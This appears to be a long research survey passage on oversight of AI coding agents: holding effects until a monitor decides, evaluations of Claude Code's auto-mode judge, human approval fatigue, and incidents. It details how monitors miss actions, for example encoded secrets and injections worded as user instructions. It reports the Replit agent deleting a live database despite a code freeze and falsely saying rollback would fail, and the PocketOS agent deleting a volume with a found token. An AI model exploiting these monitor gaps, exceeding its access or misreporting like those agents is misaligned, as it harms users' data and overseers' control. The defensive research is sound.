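A cascade of checks works badly with a deadline that fails open, meaning that the action runs if the answer is late. Agent-Sentry's fast layers would answer well within Copilot Studio's one-second deadline, but its judge takes 1.2 seconds on average. The late answers would mostly be for actions that the fast layers couldn't decide, and the agent would carry these out without a verdict. An operator could give these few actions a longer deadline, or block them until the judge answers. To check whether late answers let actions through, the operator can make the checker wait two seconds before it answers and see whether a harmless test action still runs.

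## Holding an action's effects until a decision is made

A late answer from a check does harm only if the action has already taken effect or the agent can't continue without the answer. When the repository-tidying agent deletes a file, its next command needs to behave as if the file were gone, but the file can stay on the developer's disk for the time being. The check can therefore finish after the agent proposes the action, as long as it finishes before the effect becomes irreversible. Edit automata get their extra power by holding effects in this way, and Tether's commit-or-discard step does so for a single command.

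How long the decision can wait depends on the effect:

| Effect | How to hold it | What the agent gets in the meantime | When the decision is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file | Staging: make the change in a copy that only the agent sees | The changed copy | Before the change reaches the real file |
| Posting the status report | Stalling: keep the request on the machine | A stand-in reply, such as "accepted" | Before the request goes out |
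| Fetching a web page | No way to hold it, because the agent needs the page | Nothing | At once |

### Kairos

Hempel and colleagues built Kairos, published in October 2026, around this distinction. It runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The only channels out of it are the project folder, the network and the user's terminal. Everything that goes through them passes a monitor on the real machine. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts such as `upload.py` all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file operations and network requests, so the agent needs no modification and can be closed-source.

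For each effect the monitor returns one of three verdicts: release, refuse or defer. It first applies a policy in which the operator lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties that may receive it. No model takes part in this step:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources, and the destination may receive the data, the monitor releases it.
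3. In all other cases the monitor defers.

For example, if the policy trusts the user's request, an address in that request passes the second step, while an address from a stranger's email doesn't.

After the monitor defers an effect, the agent keeps working on the staged files. This is speculative execution, meaning work done before a decision that may cause it to be discarded. The monitor holds whatever the agent does next together with the deferred effect. A "decision oracle", which can be a model or a person, later releases or refuses what the monitor deferred. The oracle can't decide anything else or overturn a refusal. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor treats that as a refusal, discards the held effect, and tells the agent that the effect never happened.

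In Hempel and colleagues' example, Alice's agent sets up a repository by following an online guide. Eve, an attacker, has edited the guide to include a step that installs a commit hook, a script that Git runs whenever somebody commits changes.

| Event | What the monitor sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installs the hook | A new file that stems from an untrusted page | Defers, and stages the file |
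| The agent commits its work, which runs the hook | More file changes | Holds them with the hook |
| The hook tries to send Alice's private key to Eve | A request that carries sensitive data to an outsider | Refuses |
| The oracle reviews the deferred file | The record so far, including the attempted theft | Discards the hook |

A monitor without the third verdict would have to allow or refuse the first event, the hook's installation, without enough evidence to decide. Refusing all hooks would break ordinary work, because many legitimate projects install them. If the monitor allowed this hook, it would stay in the repository even if the monitor later blocked the theft, and it could run again the next time Alice commits from outside the virtual machine.

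The example works because the hook acts early. If Eve had written it to wait a week, the oracle would have had only the file and its origin to judge by, since the monitor must decide on all held effects by the end of the task. It often has to decide sooner, because the prototype can keep only one group of held effects open, and a second effect that needs holding forces a decision on the first. A fixed rule may work better against an attacker who is willing to wait. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that also lets the agent work in a copy of the project and singles out changes to hooks and build files when the agent asks to copy its work back.

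### What Kairos guarantees

Hempel and colleagues state three guarantees, which they call confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refused.

These guarantees hold however the agent behaves, even if an attacker controls it completely, but they rest on three assumptions. First, the monitored channels are the only ways out. Second, the real machine, the virtual machine software and the monitor work correctly and stay out of the attacker's reach. Third, the company that serves the model does not collude with the attacker. This last assumption is needed because the monitor logs the agent's traffic to that company but never blocks it. The guarantees don't cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels such as the timing of permitted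 requests, or harm done purely by what the agent tells its user.

The three guarantees also don't mean that the monitor releases the right effects. Hempel and colleagues can measure that goal, authorisation, but can't guarantee it. The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text. It treats an address as trusted if the same address, ignoring capitals and spaces, came from a trusted source. It treats a message as sensitive if it contains a piece of a sensitive file. An agent could defeat the second comparison by encoding the password before sending it. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that an agent under injected instructions doesn't disguise values on purpose. A misaligned model might do so, and then only the three guarantees would still hold.

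### What the tests of Kairos measured

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, Hempel and colleagues compared Kairos with several other defences, including Progent's permission rules and CaMeL's tracking of values:

| | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
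| Kairos, refusing all it would defer | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |

The figures for the two older designs are much worse than earlier ones. Progent's developers measured 1.0% attack success on this benchmark, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL's loss of completed tasks as comparatively small. The choice of model and settings clearly affects the results a lot. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

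The strict version of Kairos, in the third row of results, stops attacks about as well as the full system, so the policy provides the security. The oracle recovers legitimate work that the policy alone would refuse. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle released all but one of the rest.

But the strict version removes both the oracle and the waiting. No version consulted the oracle as soon as each action was proposed, so the results don't show how much waiting adds over an ordinary judge model that sees only the doubtful actions. AgentDojo is also poorly suited to measuring that benefit, because none of its attacks consists of steps that are each harmless on their own. Its tools are simulated, so Kairos ran through an adapter that turned tool calls into events. The virtual machine wasn't used, and the commit hook remains only an illustration.

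Two harder benchmarks showed weaknesses in the defence. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 37.8% for an undefended agent, but the defended agent also completed fewer tasks under attack (37.1% compared with 55.5%). Hempel and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to later steps that depended on held effects. On AutoDojo, where a model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% with no defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions, such as doing whatever Alice's email asks. The oracle treated those instructions as the user's own. The rewriting model was told only whether each attempt had worked, so an attacker who studied the oracle could probably do better.

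The monitor itself added only about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% without an attack and by 33.6% under attack. Hempel and colleagues don't report how long the oracle's decisions took, or how much staged work was discarded because of refusals. As a rough guide, if 17% of 50 effects each needed a separate decision, and each decision took 1.2 seconds, as with Agent-Sentry's judge, the decisions would take about 10 seconds in total.

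Kairos doesn't necessarily hide that time, because it consults the oracle only when the held effects have to be settled, and by then something may be waiting for the answer. To save time, the check has to start at once and run while the agent works ahead. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this with models that verify intermediate answers, and returns to the last verified answer if a check fails. Workflows finished up to 48.7% sooner than when each step waited for its check. *Sherlock* addresses wrong answers rather than attacks, but in both cases a refusal wastes the work done ahead, so the method is worthwhile when refusals are rare.

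### Undoing an effect instead of holding it

An older proposal was to let the action happen and reverse it if the user objects. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people judge a result more easily than the code that would produce it. Their software pairs each action with one that undoes it. It can leave a database transaction open until the user accepts the result, and it can use Git to undo changes to files. For other services, a developer or a model writes the reverse call, and the software records whether it worked. They accepted that the model might get each new kind of call wrong once. For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email, they relied on damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach. For example, a request to send a Slack message would unlock the Slack credential but not the bank's.

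Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine undoing and holding. When an agent books a trip, their system makes the hotel reservation immediately, since it can cancel it later (perhaps for a fee), but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. They tested 500 emails that should never have gone out because something else in the task had failed:

| Method | Emails that went out |
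|---|---|
| Hold the email until the task is settled | 0 |
| Restore a saved state and retry | 200 |
| Send it, then try to compensate | 400 |
| Hold irreversible effects, but with email wrongly labelled | 300 |

The percentages apply only to this test, which used five kinds of failure in equal numbers. The last row still matters, because someone has to tell the system which effects are irreversible, and one wrong label removes the protection.

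Undo works well for files if it covers everything the agent changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that stages every change until the user commits it. After each command, it lists the changes for the agent, which can return to an earlier snapshot but can't commit anything. Claude Code was given 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. The test didn't include a user, however, and a user might have made the same mistake. The projects were also only 10 to 41 lines long, which makes a missing file easy to spot.

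Git alone undoes less of an agent's work than many developers may assume. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had agents make unwanted changes, rolled the changes back and checked whether the task could resume. It could in all 15 trials with their own system, but in none after an ordinary Git reset, because the reset leaves untracked files in place. A typical trial still had 73 differences from the original state after the Git reset.

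Cordon holds the effects of a whole task and checks them together. In one case, an agent reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises it, and posts the summary to Slack. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may carry the key. Cordon stopped all 45 such workflows before any harmful effect went out, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around dangers that appear only across several steps, so this result mainly shows that the design works as intended. Waiting for approvals made tasks take about 22% longer.

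### What holding can't solve

Once the system releases an email or a payment, a rollback can't undo it. Holding the effect only allows more time and evidence for deciding whether to release it. If a task ends with two such effects, for example a payment and a receipt, the system has to release them one after the other, so the first stands even if the second fails. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software above the two services can't prevent this unless the services cooperate.

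An agent can disclose a password just by reading it, because the text enters the model's context and usually travels to the company that runs the model. Zhong and colleagues' file system therefore pauses reads of sensitive files instead of staging them. It asks the user whether to allow the read and refuses if no answer comes.

A stand-in reply can mislead the agent. If the harness returns "accepted" for a status report that it is still holding, the agent may plan its next steps as though the team had read it. Kairos can discard files but can't erase the stand-in from the agent's context, so it sends a correction after a refusal. Some replies also contain information that no stand-in can supply. Kairos stalls requests that change something on a server, such as a request to open a support ticket, but the agent may need the ticket's number for its next step. On AgentDyn, tasks that had to continue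 past one held effect kept 90% of their usual success rate, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%.

A held edit can go out of date, just as the approval to delete `old-report` did. If a colleague changes the README while the agent's edit to it is staged, copying the staged version over the real one would erase the colleague's work. The system in *StagedWorkspace* (2026) records a fingerprint of each original file and, if the fingerprint no longer matches, leaves the edit for the agent or a reviewer to reconcile. Zhao's system tries to merge the two versions. In tests, it caught all ten conflicts between edits to the same lines and all ten cases in which edits to different lines together broke the program. It catches the second kind by running a verification command on the merged files before it changes the real ones.

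Effects can also conflict when they change different things. Suppose a refund budget has €100 left and two agents each propose an €80 refund to a different customer. A check approves both because each fits the budget when it is checked, and both go out, exceeding the budget by €60. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes protecting the decision and the effect together, so that an action goes through only if the decision is still justified at that moment.

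A longer hold gives the oracle more evidence but makes the original proposal more likely to be out of date. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) sets a deadline for each held call, after which an approval no longer counts. An approval releases only the exact call the reviewer saw. Resuming a call safely is harder than holding it. The software released with the paper can hold a call but doesn't yet send it after approval.

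## Evidence from Claude Code's auto mode and from human approvers

An action that has been held still needs a decision. In Claude Code, users used to have to approve most commands and file changes themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a judge model (Anthropic calls it a classifier) makes most of these decisions instead. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August, and according to Anthropic's current documentation it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The change has produced an unusual amount of data on both human and model approvers.

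### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode checks what the agent reads as well as what it does. Anthropic describes a probe on its servers that scans every tool result for signs of prompt injection. When the probe flags something, it adds a warning to the agent's context but leaves the flagged text in place, so the agent may still follow instructions in that text.

Each action that the agent proposes then goes through up to three steps:

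1. The harness applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, because such a rule would keep the most dangerous commands away from the judge.
2. The harness allows actions that only read, and file edits inside the project folder, without consulting the judge. Anthropic points out that the user can review these edits later in version control.
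3. The judge decides on everything else, including shell commands, web fetches and edits outside the project.

The judge works from more than twenty default rules on what to block, a list of what counts as trusted, and a few exceptions, all of which the operator can change. Its fixed instructions require it to consider an action's real effect, not just the command's wording. It can read a script such as `upload.py` if the agent wrote it earlier in the session, but if a colleague wrote it, the judge gets only the filename, even when the agent has opened the file.

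Anthropic withholds tool results from the judge because they might contain an injection. It also withholds the agent's own messages, which might claim, for example, that the user approved the action earlier. When Anthropic restored both, the judge did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well gave the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A known weakness of the chosen design is that if the agent cancels job `abc123`, the judge can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up.

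Since March, Anthropic has given the judge some extra facts that the harness collects itself. For instance, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and passes on the result. The judge also receives the project's file of standing instructions, which someone other than the user may have written.

The first of the judge's two stages outputs a single yes-or-no token and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second generates reasoning before its decision. Both stages process the same text except for the final instruction, so the server can reuse most of the first stage's computation. The second stage receives only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can clear false positives, but it can't catch actions that the first wrongly allowed and can wrongly allow more.

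When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so any task would look authorised to a judge that saw only the sub-agent's session. The judge therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts, and checks the sub-agent's actions as usual while it works. When the sub-agent finishes, the judge reviews its whole history, since an injection may have redirected it. If the judge finds a problem in this review, the harness attaches a warning to the sub-agent's report but still delivers it.

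After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, pause auto mode and bring back ordinary prompts. The March version ended the run if there was no user to prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action, which gives a persistent agent more attempts.

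Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The judge rereads these limits from the conversation each time it enforces them, so unlike a written rule, a limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space.

### The March figures

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
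| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. If the 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 30%. The increase from 6.6% to 17% comes from only five or six actions that the second stage released. The figure for synthetic leaks is more precise, at between 4% and 7%, but it describes leaks invented for the test.

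The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it, so the set contains no harmful action that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to compare inputs for the judge. Both facts suggest that the miss rate on new overeager actions is more likely above 17% than below it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good. Anthropic advised people who already review each action carefully not to replace that review with auto mode on important infrastructure.

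### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that few people review them carefully. But a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in 100 were dangerous. Measuring attention requires showing people commands they should refuse.

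Anthropic compared human approvers with auto mode through a research vendor, which gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but approving it did not run the dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. They refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

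Anthropic's counts also make it possible to work out how the two approvers overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Judge allowed | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the judge and the testers, 110 dangerous commands would have gone ahead instead of the 116 that the judge alone allowed. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the judge blocked but only 5% of the dangerous commands it missed.

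The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

The 13.6% probably understates how careful developers are with their own projects, since the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. But even if developers stopped dangerous commands four times as often in their own projects, they would stop only 54% of them. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the dangerous commands in this study, or how many acceptable commands the judge blocked. The choice of dangerous commands matters because the judge's rules already list many kinds of them.

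Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who have written rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off entirely. The realistic alternative to auto mode is therefore often no check at all.

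### Independent research on approval

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits, mostly by asking people about them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to actions.

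Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts.

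For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Most (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster.

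Both surveys rely on self-reports, in which people may overrate their own care, and neither used a representative sample. But the testers' poor results are easier to believe when so many developers admit to approving actions without looking closely.

Fatigue is only part of the explanation. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even an alert user could tell little about that effect from a prompt such as `python3 setup.py`. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in deployed agents consist of a raw command on a single line.

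This may be one reason why Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

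People also approve actions they understand but never asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Every prompt described its action in plain language.

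Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of the excessive ones. For a second group, a judge model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. This group still approved 46% of the excessive actions, though the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

People in both groups stopped more than half of the excessive actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped a far smaller share of dangerous commands. The clearer wording and short session may have helped, but the participants and tasks were also very different. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since users can welcome an offer they didn't request. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

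*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. A reviewer who sees five prompts can read them all, but by the three-hundredth routine prompt the same reviewer will probably click "approve" on a malicious one. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the ones that mattered. The best policy depended on how quickly people were assumed to tire. Auto mode asks for the user's attention mostly when the judge has refused repeatedly. That doesn't help with actions the judge wrongly allows, because the user never sees a prompt for them.

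### Tests of auto mode in use and under attack

In August Anthropic also published a comparison based on real use. A model graded sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

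These percentages don't measure how often serious harm occurs in either mode, because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involved serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the 63 would be 6.3% of them. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and contain more to flag, the 63 would be only 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is weaker evidence than the tester study, where both approvers reviewed the same commands.

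Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the judge against deliberate attacks by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more context about the repository. Apollo then retested the judge on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened judge caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

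Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are the better test, since Anthropic could have fitted the judge to the shared ones. If the judge had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss nearly 8% of them. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened judge, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions of every kind, harmless ones included.

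Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare auto mode with Auto-review, the equivalent mode in OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 prompt-injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times against every model. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent | No permission check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
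| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0% result covers Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. If the unguarded average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test is good evidence that these models resist such injections but shows very little about the judge. Auto-review had more attacks to stop, and reduced the successful attacks on Codex from about 137 to 42. An operator choosing between the two products would still prefer 0% to 5.83%, but the 0% seems to be due mostly to the agent's model.

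Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, so none of the tested models had an obvious advantage. But repeating a scenario ten times adds less information than testing ten new ones. With no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, attacks could still work in as many as 4% of similar scenarios. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

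Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's post of the same name, agreed that a judge is better than constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a third-party package's documentation tells the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a helper program that steals the user's data. The command looks like normal preparation, and the judge hasn't read the helper's harmful code. An outside researcher later got past auto mode in small trials.

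Anthropic ran or paid for all the tests in its August announcement and chose which results to publish about its own product. This is a reason for caution about the exact figures and anything it left out, such as false positives. The main comparison is still plausible, given what developers say about their own habits. The judge's 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands is also close to what *Tether* found when outside researchers tested a copy of auto mode on harmful agent runs.

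### Requests that leave the scope open

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. In one of the vaguer ones, the user says that some stale jobs "could use attention". For each request, an answer key listed the objects the agent was allowed to touch.

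The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected objects outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81%. The missed actions divide as follows:

| | Out-of-scope actions | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| File edits inside the project, exempt from the judge | 51 | 51 (100%) |
| Actions that the judge checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) |
| Total | 142 | 115 (81.0%) |

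In the formula for the share of harmful actions that take effect, coverage *c* was therefore 64% and the judge's miss rate *m* was 70.3%. The exemption for edits accounts for nearly half of the misses, but the judge's own errors were the larger problem. If the judge had also checked the edits and missed harmful ones at the same rate, that share would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. The judge also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it checked.

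The exemption mattered because the simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or removing an object, it edited the record directly. On most real computing clusters, editing a local file wouldn't cancel a job. But some teams control their servers through configuration files in a repository, so an edit there can lead to a real change. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade the judge.

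They also say that 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden objects side by side. The test measures how auto mode handles a hard kind of request, not how common such requests are. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), another benchmark of vague instructions, agents crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs, so vague instructions are a problem for the agents as well as for the judges.

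In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They counted only actions that went to the judge. They then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope and had each judge reconsider the same actions. For example, they specified that the agent may delete only development files that belong to Alex and to the login component.

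| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorised actions blocked, original request | 37% | 10% | 31% |
| Out-of-scope actions allowed, scope stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Authorised actions blocked, scope stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

With the original requests, none of the three judges blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Chance could explain why Claude Code's 54% was better than the 70% in the earlier test, since there were only 24 actions. When given the same 24 actions three times, its judge allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

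The judges missed these actions largely because they lacked the rule they needed. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read mentioned the limit that the action broke. But a judge can still refuse when a request is vague, and Anthropic instructs its own judge that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. By that standard, many of these misses were real failures. A user who read the approval prompt would have an advantage over the judge here, because they know whose branches they meant.

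More capable judge models didn't solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions than before. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because its new judge, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every second-stage question and the harness treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The judges also made errors when the scope was explicit. Codex's judge rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run it rated 30 actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, but still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

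Other errors come from withholding tool results from the judge. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier query result that the judge never sees. Yang and colleagues tested this with ten model settings under a common procedure. Judges that were told the scope missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. The study did not test tool results that contained an injection, the risk that leads Anthropic to leave them out. A harness might get most of the benefit by looking up the job's owner itself and passing only that fact to the judge, much as Claude Code now does with `git status`.

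Stating the scope helped the agents more than it helped the judges. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. However, Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were always complete and correct, which a real user's instructions often won't be.

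It may also be hard to get people to commit to such limits in advance. A third group in Yan's study could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions went back to a prompt, where they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. This group stopped fewer excessive actions than either of the others.

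## Incidents in which agents did damage or were stopped

Agents have also gone beyond their instructions in real work, sometimes doing great damage. Learning from such an incident requires knowing what authority the agent had, what checks its action had to pass, and where something could have stopped it. Published accounts usually cover the first two at least in part, but readers mostly have to infer the third.

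### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts its users' apps. After nine days the agent deleted the live database, although Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

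The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and SaaStr says that Replit's software offered no way to enforce one. The app also used the same database for development and live data, so a session meant for experiments had full access to the live data. A judge model that read Lemkin's messages would probably have blocked the deletion, because the deletion contradicted explicit instructions. Giving the agent a database login that couldn't change live data would have been a more dependable way to stop it.

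Replit's chief executive told users that the company was automatically separating development and live databases (Fortune, 2025). According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because when the user publishes the app, any changes the agent has made to the structure of the development database also apply to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the last safeguard depends on the user reading the prompt. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the column's data is lost.

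The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. This nearly made the loss permanent, but he recovered the data anyway. No check on actions could have caught the false statement.

### Two routes to the same deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder had an agent working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database.

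Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms the request and the token, which covered everything in the account. Crane says that no Railway token could be limited by operation, environment or resource, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the set-up screen didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, such as one project or environment, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live data.

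Three safeguards might have helped:

- Written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. It ran one anyway.
- Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands. Crane doesn't say whether they were active, or whether a permission prompt appeared.
- Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to undo it. The agent called Railway's programming interface directly, and there the deletion took effect at once.

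An earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab describes how Railway's code chose between the two kinds of deletion. The code deleted immediately if the caller hadn't asked for a delay, or if details such as the user's identity were missing. A lack of information therefore led to irreversible deletion, the opposite of the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

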